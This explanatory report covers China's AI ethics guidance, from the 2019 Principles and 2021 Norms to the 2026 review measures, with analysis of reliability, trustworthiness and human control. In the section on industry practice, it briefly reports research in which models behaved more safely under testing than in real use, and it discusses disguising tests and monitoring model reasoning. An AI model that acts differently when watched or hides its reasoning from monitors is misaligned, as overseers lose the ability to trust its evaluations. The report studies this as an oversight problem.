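# China's national AI ethics guidance: reliability, trustworthiness and human control

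## What is China's AI ethics guidance, who writes it, and does it bind anyone?

AI ethics guidance is written advice on how people should build, sell, run and use artificial intelligence. It covers matters such as fairness, privacy, safety and who is responsible for harm. Some guidance only states values, while some sets out steps an organisation must take before a project can go ahead.

Chinese ministries, a technical standards committee and state-appointed experts have published AI ethics guidance since 2019. They repeatedly call for AI to be "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信), meaning that people can direct and stop it and that it behaves dependably. Most of the guidance is not binding by itself. The main exception is ethics review, in which a committee or service centre examines an AI project and can approve it, require changes or refuse it. Under measures ministries issued in 2023,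 universities, hospitals and companies whose AI research touches ethically sensitive areas have had to set up review committees. As of early December 2026, China has no general AI law, so the force of each text depends on who issued it and in what form.

### Who writes it

China's national AI ethics guidance starts with the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. The plan is mostly an industrial strategy to make China a leading centre of AI by 2030, but it also set deadlines of 2020 for ethical norms in some fields and 2025 for a first system of AI laws, norms and policies. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) coordinated the work, and a National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee was set up in 2019 to handle ethics.

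This committee wrote the two founding texts. It published the Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence (the 2019 Principles) on 17 June 2019 and the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence (the 2021 Norms) on 25 September 2021. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, published an English version of the Principles in *Translation* (2019). CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated the Norms in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). According to their preamble, the Norms are meant to carry out both the 2017 plan and the 2019 Principles.

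More recent texts come from other parts of the state. A National Science and Technology Ethics Committee now has an AI subcommittee, which drafted the guidelines on robot research that MOST released on 30 November 2026, according to 温 (2026) in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) led the ten departments behind the Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial), or 2026 Measures. They adopted the text on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, and MIIT announced it on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). MOST coordinates science and technology ethics overall, while MIIT and the other departments apply and supervise the AI part, according to *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*,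 a notice from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

No Chinese regulator has more power over AI, data and online services than the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). In September 2025, two bodies under the CAC, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre, released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (Framework 2.0), a technical and policy document that pairs risks with countermeasures. Companies also take part in this work, including Alibaba and Huawei, which appear in the framework's acknowledgments.

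State research institutes prepare studies and proposals but issue no rules. The best known is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to MIIT. Another MIIT institute, CCID (中国电子信息产业发展研究院), published *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* in April 2025. The study sorts the ethical risks of AI into five kinds, from infringement of personal rights to loss of control. The department that wrote it also serves as MIIT's legal service centre, so its researchers are institutionally close to the people who draft the rules.

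### Who must obey, and what follows a breach

National laws rank highest. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, or its Standing Committee passes them, and they bind everyone within their scope and specify penalties. Under the Cybersecurity Law, an operator of critical infrastructure that fails to protect its network can now be fined up to 10 million yuan (about US$1.43 million), and other network operators up to 2 million yuan, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Both maximums apply only where the consequences are grave. *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (金, 2026) describes a smaller case, in which a Beijing company's app, whose features included AI avatars, collected records of what users installed and deleted even when they were not using it. The internet authorities ordered the company to stop, warned it and fined it. They did not need an ethics text to act, because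 excessive data collection is an offence under the Cybersecurity Law and the privacy law, which they used as their legal basis.

Departmental rules rank below laws and the State Council's regulations. Ministries and regulators issue them, and they bind the firms in their field. They include the rules on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023 (DigiChina's *Forum*, 2023), and those on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Sheehan and Singer judge that the main motive for China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs as secondary concerns. Most of what China publishes as AI ethics ranks below departmental rules.

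"Trial" measures (试行) are harder to classify. They are in force, but the label signals that the issuers expect to revise them. Ten bodies, including MOST (科技部 in Chinese) and the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission, issued the general Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial) in September 2023. The covering notice, 科技部's *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), told government departments and other organisations throughout the country to carry the measures out. Article 4 of the measures, in 科技部's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), requires organisations in the life sciences, medicine, AI and similar fields to set up a review committee if their research enters ethically sensitive areas.

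The 2026 Measures adapt that general procedure to AI. MIIT's explanation, 工业和信息化部科技司's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), traces both sets of measures to a March 2022 policy document from the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council. Universities, research institutes, healthcare providers and companies must comply, according to MLex's *China rolls out first comprehensive AI ethics framework with review rules* (2026).

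The consequences of ignoring trial measures are less clear. The 2023 measures came out as an attachment to a notice, not as a ministerial order, and under China's Administrative Penalty Law such a document cannot create its own penalties. Any sanction has to come from a law, most likely the Science and Technology Progress Law, which Article 1 of the measures names as a basis. Under that law, authorities can respond to unethical research by ordering corrections, ending a project, taking back public money and, in serious cases, barring those responsible from publicly funded research for a time. A university that relies on state grants therefore seems to have more to lose than a company that funds its own research. The 2026 Measures also contain provisions on supervision and legal responsibility, according to Digital Watch's *China sets trial ethics rules for AI science and technology activities*.

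China's national standards are either mandatory (prefix GB) or recommended (prefix GB/T). Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law requires suppliers of network products and services to meet the mandatory ones (CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). The basic safety requirements for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, are a recommended standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 (CSET, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2026). Departing from a recommended standard is not in itself an offence, but a regulator may still assess a service against it.

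TC260's frameworks and practice guidelines are voluntary. On 19 May 2026 the committee published its Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0, for developers, service providers and users. The official description, quoted in World Internet Conference (2026), is a "principle-based and reference technical document". SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* says the text "does not create new rules". SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) mentions lower compliance risks as a reason a company might follow it anyway.

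Norms written by experts have the least force. CSET notes that the 2021 Norms specify no enforcement method or punishment for violations. The same is true of the 2019 Principles, which only set out what the parties to AI development "should" do.

Weak documents can still gain force later in at least two ways, one of which is ethics review. Under Article 3 of the 2023 measures, researchers must respect the norms of science and technology ethics as well as the law, which gives a review committee grounds to hold a project to a text that binds nobody directly. The robot guidelines seem well suited to this use. Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee that drafted them, told 刘 (2026), in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*, that review committees should get better at judging the changing risks of robots and at following projects after approval.

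Guidance can also become binding through technical standards. TC260 published the first version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024. Four months later, it had drafted a plan of the standards needed to implement the framework, and standards on labelling AI-generated content have since come into effect. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer, who describe this sequence, expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

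The main documents, in order of date, are these:

| Date | Document | Issuer | Status | Addressees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | State Council | Government policy plan | Ministries and local governments |
| 17 June 2019 | 2019 Principles | National expert committee on AI governance | Expert norms, not binding | All parties to AI development |
| 25 September 2021 | 2021 Norms | Same expert committee | Expert norms, not binding | People and organisations that manage, develop, supply or use AI |
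| March 2022 | Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics | General offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council | Party and government policy directive | Party and government bodies, research organisations |
| In force 15 August 2023 | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services | CAC and six other departments | Departmental rules, binding | Providers of generative AI services to the public |
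| September 2023 | Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial) | MOST and nine other bodies | Trial measures, in force | Universities, research and medical institutions, companies |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | TC260 | Not binding | Developers, service providers, users |
| 25 April 2025, in force 1 November 2025 | GB/T 45654-2025, basic safety requirements for generative AI services | State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration | Recommended national standard | Providers of generative AI services |
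| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | TC260 and the computer emergency response centre | Not binding | Standards bodies, ministries, developers |
| 28 October 2025, in force 1 January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | National law | The state (AI article); network operators and suppliers (other duties) |
| 20 March 2026, public in April | 2026 Measures | MIIT and nine other departments | Trial measures | Universities, research institutes, healthcare providers, companies |
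| 19 May 2026 | Ethics-Safety Guidelines for AI Applications 1.0 | TC260 | Practice guideline, not binding | Developers, service providers, users |
| 30 November 2026 | Ethics guidelines for research and development of intelligent robots | MOST, from a draft by the AI ethics subcommittee | Guidance | Robot developers, researchers, review committees |

### The Cybersecurity Law and the missing AI law

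The October 2025 amendment added AI to the Cybersecurity Law. According to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, some members of the Standing Committee, local governments and members of the public had asked for the law to respond to AI by both supporting innovation and guarding against risk. The resulting Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, build up training data and computing power, improve "AI ethical norms" (人工智能伦理规范), and strengthen risk monitoring and security supervision.

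That sentence assigns tasks only to the state and gives companies no new duty. The higher fines in the same amendment apply to network protection. The closest thing to an ethical obligation for companies is Article 10, a general provision that requires network operators to respect social morality and observe business ethics, whether or not they use AI.

Some Chinese scholars read more into the new Article 20. In an interview in 法治日报's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences calls it a solid legal basis for trustworthy, reliable and controllable AI. The law professor Zou Xuegeng argues, in a newspaper article translated in Cowhig's *2026* (2026), that it puts into statute an approach previously scattered across various regulations. Both have a point about the ministries, because officials who draft ethics norms can now cite a national law. But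 a court would still struggle to find anything in Article 20 that a developer had breached. Since 7 September 2026, judges have had separate guidance from the Supreme People's Court for disputes over AI face-swapping and voice cloning.

China is preparing a general AI law but has set no date for it. The State Council announced the work in 2023. By October 2025 the project had stalled, and Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025) took the cybersecurity amendment as a sign that the government preferred a more flexible framework. On 11 May 2026 the State Council revived the project in a legislative plan that promised faster progress on "comprehensive" legislation for the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee's plan of the same day was more reserved. It called for the departments concerned to continue research and drafting, and said the committee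 would take up a bill as circumstances allowed. 法治日报's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes both plans.

The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said on 31 July that it would speed up the AI law, according to the headline of IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). Its official Wang Ruomeng repeated the promise on 3 November and also mentioned safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI, so ethics guidance would continue alongside a law. 财新网's report on his remarks, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), noted that China still had no unified national AI statute. Zhi defends the slow route. He wants rules for separate fields first, and a single law only once legislators understand the technology, its uses and the existing supervision system well enough.

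### What the Chinese words mean

安全 (ānquán) means both "safety" from accidents and "security" against attackers and other threats. DigiChina's translators keep both meanings by writing "safe/secure", but others choose one, and their choices differ. Mok's *National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity* (2026) gives "Ethics-Safety" as the English for 伦理安全 in the title of the TC260 guidelines of May 2026. A month earlier, LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) had used "Ethical Security" for the draft of the same text. One draft standard on training data has 安全 twice in its title, and CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* translates it as "security" the first time and "safety" the second. "AI safety" in an English translation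 of a Chinese document may therefore cover hacking or politically unwelcome content as well as accidents and runaway systems.

The other key terms all begin with 可, "can" or "-able". Adding 控 (control) gives 可控, "controllable"; adding 信 (believe or trust) gives 可信, "trustworthy" or "credible"; and adding 靠 (lean on) gives 可靠, "reliable". A machine that does exactly the same thing every time is reliable, but it is not controllable if it has no off switch. The goal in the 2019 Principles is AI that is "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable", while the 2021 Norms pair 可控 with 可信, under the heading 确保可控可信 in 科技部's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021).

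可控 also appears in an older political phrase, 自主可控, "independent and controllable", which is about national self-reliance, meaning chips and software that foreign suppliers cannot cut off. Zhi uses the word both ways in the same interview, first for AI that is trustworthy, reliable and controllable, and later for technology that China itself controls. In the ethics texts, 可控 refers to people's control over a machine, including the right to switch it off.

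## What do the 2019 principles and 2021 norms ask for, and what makes AI trustworthy?

The 2019 Principles fill two printed pages. Before publishing them, the expert committee invited suggestions online, held several rounds of expert discussion and consulted other parties, according to the Chinese release. They apply to everyone with a part in AI development. In DigiChina's translation, the eight principles are:

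1. Harmony and friendliness. AI should serve humanity's common well-being, conform to human values and respect human rights. Nobody should abuse it or turn it to malicious ends.
2. Fairness and justice. Developers should remove bias and discrimination from data collection, algorithm design, product development and use.
3. Inclusivity and sharing. AI should save resources, narrow the gaps between regions and help disadvantaged groups adapt. Data and platform monopolies are to be avoided.
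4. Respect for privacy. People have a right to know what happens to their data and to choose, and should have better means of withdrawing permission.
5. Security/safety and controllability. AI systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and gradually auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy.
6. Shared responsibility. Developers, users and others should obey laws and ethical norms and know what each of them answers for. People should hear about the risks and effects an AI application may have.
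7. Open collaboration. Disciplines, sectors and countries should work towards an international framework that respects each country's own principles and practices.
8. Agile governance. Those in charge should find and resolve risks as AI develops, and keep studying the potential risks of more advanced AI.

A company can act on some of these principles itself, for example by checking its training data for bias. Others are mostly work for governments, since no single developer can close the gap between rich and poor provinces or negotiate an international framework. The committee also didn't rank the principles, so they give a developer no guidance on choosing between an explainable model and a more accurate opaque one.

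### The 2021 Norms

The 2021 Norms are longer and more specific, with 25 articles in six chapters. Article 3 first sets six basic norms for everyone, and four of the chapters assign duties to particular groups. In CSET's translation, the six norms are to advance human welfare, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and security, ensure controllability and trustworthiness, strengthen accountability, and improve the "cultivation of ethics".

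Some of the six norms are fairly concrete. Under the fairness norm, providers should help vulnerable groups and offer them alternatives where necessary, which might mean keeping a staffed counter for customers who cannot use an app. Under the accountability norm, humans always bear final responsibility, so a company cannot blame its model. Under the ethics norm, people should learn about AI ethics and neither underestimate nor exaggerate the risks. The norm on controllability and trustworthiness covers only control, including the right to stop a system at any time. Article 12 later covers what makes a system dependable.

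Article 2 sorts people by what they do with AI. Managers plan, write policies and standards, allocate resources and supervise. Developers do research and build products. Suppliers produce, operate and sell AI products and services, and users buy, consume or operate them. An organisation can have more than one role. If a bank buys software that scores loan applications, the financial regulator is a manager, the software company is a developer and supplier, and the bank is a user. The bank is arguably also a supplier, because it runs the scoring as part of its own service.

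Articles 5 to 22 contain the 18 specific norms. Of the sources used here, only MOST's Chinese text gives them in full. Five of the norms are for managers, who are mostly government officials. Among other things, managers should keep AI policy realistic and not chase quick results (Article 5), set an example in AI ethics (Article 6), monitor risks and give early warning (Article 8), and encourage cooperation across fields and borders (Article 9).

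Under Article 7, officials should define the duties and limits of their authority over AI, and the conditions and procedures for exercising it. They should respect people's privacy, freedom, dignity and safety, and must not infringe the rights of people or organisations by exercising power improperly. A regulator that demanded the full account history of every loan applicant, with no stated purpose, would seem to breach the article, but it does not name a body the applicants could complain to. Article 7 also covers officials' power over AI rather than their own use of it. A police force that buys face recognition is a user under Article 2, so the norms for users seem to fit it better.

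Four of the norms, Articles 10 to 13, apply to developers. Under Article 10, they should review their own work and take no part in research that violates ethics. Under Article 11, their data should be complete, timely, consistent, standardised and accurate. Real data can fall far short of this. CAICT's 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, cites a Tsinghua University study that classed 46.6% of the Chinese vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT models as polluted. Under Article 13, developers should strengthen ethics review while they collect data and write algorithms, and consider the needs of different groups. For example, if a bank has lent mainly to salaried workers in cities, its records contain little information about farmers for a model to learn from. Article 12, on safety and transparency, is the most technical of the 18 norms.

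The four norms for suppliers read more like consumer protection:

- Article 14 tells suppliers to follow market rules, respect intellectual property and not use data or platform monopolies to disrupt competition.
- Article 15 covers product quality. Suppliers should monitor their products and evaluate them in use, so that defects do not injure people, damage property or expose private data. They may not sell anything that falls short of quality standards.
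- Under Article 16, suppliers should clearly tell users that a product or service contains AI and label what it can and cannot do. They should also give users a simple way to choose or leave the AI mode.
- Article 17 asks for emergency plans and plans to compensate losses. Suppliers should respond to feedback, guard against systemic failures and be ready to help others intervene in a system.

Whom Article 16 protects can depend on who counts as a "user". If the bank is the user of the loan software, the software company fulfils the article by informing the bank. The applicant, who has most to lose from a wrong score, may never hear that a model was involved. The article protects the applicant only if the bank counts as a supplier and the applicant as its user, and the Norms do not settle that. The 2019 Principles were somewhat broader, because their principle of shared responsibility includes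 a general right to know when AI is used.

Five norms apply to users. Before adopting a product, they should evaluate it and consider everyone with an interest in it (Article 18). They should learn where it does and does not work, and respect people's right not to use AI (Article 19). Article 20 bans illegal uses and harm to national security, public safety or the public interest. Users should report security flaws, policy gaps and regulation that has fallen behind (Article 21). They should also learn to operate and maintain a system and to handle emergencies (Article 22).

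### Reliability and Article 12

Neither text defines reliability. Engineers usually call a system reliable if it performs its intended function under stated conditions for a stated period. A claim of reliability therefore needs to specify the task, the conditions, the period and a tolerable rate of failure. For example, a bank could claim that its model will make a serious error in fewer than one in 1,000 applications from salaried customers over the next year.

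Testing such a claim can take thousands of cases. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no error in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 1,000, that chance falls below 5% only after about 3,000 tests. So a bank that tried the model on 200 applications and found no serious error would still know little about whether the model met the claim. The 3,000 cases would also have to resemble the applications the bank will receive.

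The committee treated reliability as one quality among several. It is part of the overall goal of the 2019 Principles and also appears in the fifth principle. Article 12 of the 2021 Norms repeats much of that principle and adds understandability, adaptability, verifiability and predictability. Under Article 12, developers should improve transparency, explainability, understandability, reliability and controllability when they design, implement and apply algorithms. They should also strengthen a system's resilience, adaptability and resistance to interference, and gradually make AI verifiable, auditable, supervisable, traceable, predictable and trustworthy.

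The committee did not define any of the 14 terms. The table gives each term's ordinary technical meaning and, for the loan model, evidence that could reasonably satisfy it.

| Property | Meaning | Evidence for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency (透明性) | People can find out that the system is in use, what it is for and what data it draws on | A public description of the model's purpose, data sources and known limits |
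| Explainability (可解释性) | Someone can give the reasons for a particular output | For each refusal, the factors that lowered the score and by how much |
| Understandability (可理解性) | The people concerned can follow those reasons | A trial in which applicants correctly restate why the bank refused them |
| Reliability (可靠性) | The system does its task consistently under stated conditions | Its error rate on several thousand past loans, against a limit the bank set beforehand |
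| Controllability (可控性) | People can direct, correct and stop the system | A drill in which staff overrule scores and switch the model off |
| Resilience (韧性) | The system keeps working or recovers after a fault | A test in which engineers cut off one source of credit data |
| Adaptability (自适应性) | The system adjusts when conditions change | Its accuracy before and after a sharp rise in unemployment |
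| Resistance to interference (抗干扰能力) | Noise or manipulation does not distort the result | Scores for the same applications after testers add irrelevant changes or forged payslips |
| Verifiable (可验证) | Others can check a specific claim about the system | A test or proof that a higher income, with all else equal, never lowers the score |
| Auditable (可审核) | An independent reviewer can examine the system and its records | An auditor's report, after access to the code, data and earlier versions |
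| Supervisable (可监督) | People can watch the system as it runs and step in | Alerts to risk staff when refusals rise suddenly, and a record of what they did |
| Traceable (可追溯) | People can reconstruct how a result came about and who was responsible | A log that links each decision to its input data, model version and responsible employee |
| Predictable (可预测) | People can foresee how the system will behave in new cases | Staff forecasts for new applications, compared with the model's actual scores |
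| Trustworthy (可信赖) | People have good grounds to rely on the system for a given purpose | All of the evidence above, weighed against what a wrong loan decision would cost |

Some of these properties can conflict. A model that adapts by retraining itself every night is harder to predict, and an auditor who examined it in March has not examined the version that runs in June. The bank could require new tests before each update, but the model would then adapt more slowly. A log detailed enough to trace every decision also holds a lot of personal data, which the bank should protect under Article 3. The committee did not discuss such trade-offs.

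Explainability may be the hardest of the 14 to achieve with large models. If a loan model only adds up points for income, debt and past defaults, the bank can see how much each one counted toward the decision. CAICT points out that a language model may have hundreds of billions of parameters (numbers set during training), and that nobody can easily trace how much each one contributed to an answer. Such a model can write an explanation of its decision, but the explanation may not match the calculation that produced the decision.

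A buyer may also be unable to gather the evidence. According to CAICT, companies that build on someone else's model often do not know its data or parameters, so they can only add safeguards around the model afterwards. If the bank's supplier will not open its records, the bank can still measure error rates and run a shutdown drill, but it cannot audit the training data.

The wording of Article 12 is also vague. "Improve", "strengthen" and "step by step" call for progress but set no standard a developer could use to decide when a system is good enough to release.

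Trustworthiness comes last in Article 12, after the properties that would justify trust. That order makes sense, because people can trust a system that does not deserve it. Wang and Liu's *How is "Trust" Between Humans and Machines Possible?* argues that what people call trust in AI is a functional reliance on its expected performance. This reliance can become a false sense of security, they write, when people cannot see how a system works and project feelings onto it. In the bank, loan officers who have seen a thousand sensible scores may stop checking the next one, so an auditor can learn very little about the model from their confidence. Wang and Liu would base trust on human control and a clear line of responsibility.

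### How CAICT made trustworthiness measurable

Two months before the Norms appeared, CAICT and JD Explore Academy, a research laboratory of the e-commerce company JD, published the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which tried to turn such ideas into engineering. It opens with Xi Jinping's remark to the Politburo in October 2018 on the need to ensure that AI is secure, reliable and controllable. The preface then argues that industry urgently needs to turn abstract principles into technologies and products.

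The white paper lists five characteristics of trustworthy AI: it is reliable and controllable, is transparent and explainable, protects data, makes responsibilities clear, and is diverse and inclusive. "Reliable" is one part of "trustworthy", as it is in Article 12. The list is also close to foreign ones. MacroPolo's *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021), by the China analyst Matt Sheehan, found that the list matched a framework from the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly.

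*Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, a CAICT presentation (Wang Yuntao, 2023), includes a chart of the work companies do for each characteristic at different stages of a project. For a reliable and controllable system, a company plans how a human can take over, tests the system's security and robustness, checks that its results are reproducible, and monitors it in operation. For clear responsibility, the company improves the system's logs, tests whether decisions can be traced, and sets up a way to compensate people. The chart also includes fairness tests and a legal review of how the company collects, uses and stores data.

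Wang also presents "four rulers" for judging trustworthiness, which he credits to the computer scientist Tao Dacheng. Stability is the ability to resist malicious attacks. Interpretability means humans can understand the system's decisions. Privacy protection means the system does not divulge private information about individuals or groups, and fairness means it treats all users fairly. These four criteria are easier to test than "trustworthy", though some are much more exact than others.

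Stability is fairly easy to measure by attacking the system and counting how often the attacks succeed. Wang mentions a report that the company RealAI unlocked 19 mobile phones by fooling their face recognition with specially made glasses. But his definition is narrower than reliability. A loan model could resist every attack and still misjudge honest applicants, so the bank would also need to measure ordinary error rates.

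Privacy has the most exact measure, at least for one kind of leak. The white paper recommends differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to a calculation so that its results reveal very little about any one person. Suppose D and D′ are two sets of loan records that differ in a single customer. A method M is differentially private at level ε if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

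Adding or removing one customer's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 0.1 that factor is about 1.1, so an outsider who sees the result can hardly tell whether the record was there. At ε = 3 it is about 20, which gives weak protection. More noise increases privacy but makes the results less accurate, so someone has to choose how much to add. The white paper also recommends federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their raw data.

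Fairness is much less settled. The phrase "treats all users fairly" does not specify a measure, and sensible measures can conflict. Suppose 100 people from a city and 100 from the countryside apply for loans, and 80 of the city applicants and 60 of the rural ones would repay. A perfectly accurate model approves exactly those people. It is fair by error rate, because it makes no errors in either group, but it approves city applicants more often. To approve 70 in each group, the bank would have to refuse ten city applicants who would have repaid and lend to ten rural applicants who will not. No test can decide which result is fairer, so the bank or its regulator has to choose a measure before anyone can test the model.

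CAICT launched a "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" programme in April 2021 and invited Chinese companies to submit products for testing. MacroPolo expected the first evaluations to be crude because the concepts were still hard to define, but thought they could become central to AI governance in China and abroad.

In a presentation two years later, Wang said that "empty talk" about trustworthy AI is not enough and that it is hard to get programmers to solve ethical problems. He also reported that some scholars see companies' published AI principles as moral whitewashing. One of his examples of more practical work concerns recommendation algorithms, which can trap people in an "information cocoon" of similar items. His remedies, all of which an engineer could build, include a button for reporting unwanted recommendations, a model that learns from those reports, and suggestions from categories related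 to what a user has recently viewed. He gave no figures on whether users then saw a wider range of items.

### From measurable properties to industry practice

CAICT's January 2026 report extends this work to generative AI and to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. It draws on the 2021 white paper but is mainly about safety and security, and it spends less time on what trustworthiness means than on who in a company should do what. Its framework has the name "two horizontals, three verticals" (两横三纵). The horizontals are management and technology, and the verticals are the development, deployment and application of a system. Together they make a grid, with tasks such as these:

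| Stage | Management | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Set red lines and an acceptable level of risk; assess the effects on people and society at the start of a project | Screen training data; train the model to tell safe answers from unsafe ones; attack it and test it for false statements |
| Deployment | Prefer local installation in sensitive fields such as finance; test the configuration and safeguards before launch | Scan code and software frameworks for flaws; filter harmful requests by keyword and by meaning; limit what agents may do |
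| Application | Build risk checks into daily work; complete the security assessment and government filing that generative services need | Control access; watermark output; monitor for faults and attacks; reassess the system as it changes |

The grid covers much of the Norms' guidance for developers and suppliers, in more detail. Where Article 12 has only the word "reliability", CAICT describes how to test for hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in a model's output. A factual hallucination contradicts the world, so testers compare answers with authoritative sources or a bank of questions with known answers. A faithfulness hallucination contradicts what the user supplied, so testers compare the answer with the user's request and the earlier conversation. For example, if an applicant's file gives a monthly income of 8,000 yuan and the model's summary gives 18,000, the summary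 contains a faithfulness hallucination that outside sources would not reveal.

In CAICT's tests, language models hallucinated in more than 10% of outputs, and models that also handle images or sound did so in more than 30%. CAICT does not say which models it tested or what questions it asked. Hallucination rates depend heavily on how hard the questions are, so these figures are evidence that the problem was common, but they can't be used to predict how often a given model would make errors in a bank.

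The report recommends red-team security tests, in which specialists attack a model to try to make it leak information or break its rules. CAICT also runs a shared test, the AI Safety Benchmark, with more than 30 other organisations. It has over a million test items and more than 20 methods of attack, and covers over 30 types of safety problem, grouped under red lines, data security and social ethics. A separate set for models that write code has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages. A 2025 revision added tests of particular applications and of the risks of the most advanced models.

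All such tests assume that a model behaves the same way when it is not being tested. CAICT cites research in which models with strong reasoning or a memory behaved more safely in tests than in ordinary use. This undermines test results as evidence of the reliability and predictability that Article 12 asks for. The report's remedies include misleading a model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use, disguising tests as routine tasks, and monitoring the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. None is foolproof, since a capable model may recognise the disguise or leave its real reasons out of the text.

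The report's industry examples show how companies combine several properties in one system. In intelligent mine dispatch, where a wrong instruction could set off a chain of accidents, the model must attach a confidence level and its main reasons to each output. The system then checks the output again against a built-in library of safety rules. Giving reasons makes the output easier to explain, while the rule check makes the system more reliable. However, the rules can only catch dangers that engineers anticipated.

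According to CAICT, real financial companies commonly correct bias in risk models by adjusting the weight of different features and adding data that reflect risk experts' knowledge. The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China has trained a model on its credit experts' reasoning to assess the risk of lending to companies. CAICT presents these as good practice, but it doesn't report error rates before and after these changes or say which measure of fairness the companies used.

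### No tests, thresholds or penalties

The most common objection to the Norms is that they cannot bind anyone in practice. They carry no penalties. A more basic problem is that Article 12 sets no test, error limit or deadline, so it is hard to say what would breach it. A developer that kept no logs in 2021 and poor logs in 2022 could truthfully report progress towards traceability.

The committee had some tests to draw on. Chinese standards experts had published a specification for assessing deep-learning algorithms in 2018 and a standard on testing machine-learning systems in 2019, but the Norms refer to neither. SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Trustworthiness Research Working Group* mentions both.

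One defence of the Norms' lack of detail is that the committee wrote them to guide later standards and rules. Article 24 invites government departments, companies, universities and industry associations to draw up more specific norms of their own, and Article 25 provides for revision as AI develops. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua University professor who chaired the committee, said in an interview that the Norms would give companies a fairly clear standard of conduct and government departments a useful guide. He worried that small problems, if ignored, could build up until the whole of society opposed a technology. Any thresholds set for the AI of 2021 would also soon have been out of date, since the committee finished its work more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

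Later rules partly support this. Articles 10 and 13 asked developers to review the ethics of their own work, and two years later ministries made review committees compulsory for sensitive research. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) quotes an expert who says the 2026 Measures extend and refine the same ethics system. The national standard for generative AI services is far more detailed than the Norms. For example, it sets out procedures to keep personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has permission. However, CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* questions how enforceable the standard's stricter parts are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

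Progress on the properties in Article 12 has been slower. In 2023, Cheng and Peng's *Research on the Construction of Trusted AI Standards System* still called for a master plan for trustworthy AI standards, covering both ethical concepts and technical requirements. Wang Yi, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) that China's AI rules remain scattered across different fields of law, with gaps and duplication. Wang wants a dedicated AI law with trust as its central purpose and detailed rules on trustworthy algorithms and data.

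In January 2026, after nearly five years of evaluations, CAICT wrote that the industry had not agreed on test methods, data sets or measures, and that results from different institutions were hard to compare. If two suppliers each showed a bank a good test report for their loan models, the bank might still be unable to tell which model was more reliable.

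## What does it mean to keep AI under human control?

Article 3(4) of the 2021 Norms is the main statement on human control in China's early AI ethics texts. Under this article, humans have full power to make their own decisions, and they have the right to:

- choose whether to accept a service that AI provides
- leave an interaction with AI at any time
- halt an AI system at any time.

The article ends with the overall aim, to "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

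English versions often describe the last right as a right to "terminate" a system, but the verb in the Chinese text of the Norms is 中止 (zhōngzhǐ), which usually means "suspend". Another verb with the same pronunciation, 终止, means "terminate". In Chinese contract law, a party that suspends its performance (中止) may have to resume it, while termination (终止) ends the obligation. So the expert committee probably meant a pause rather than permanent removal.

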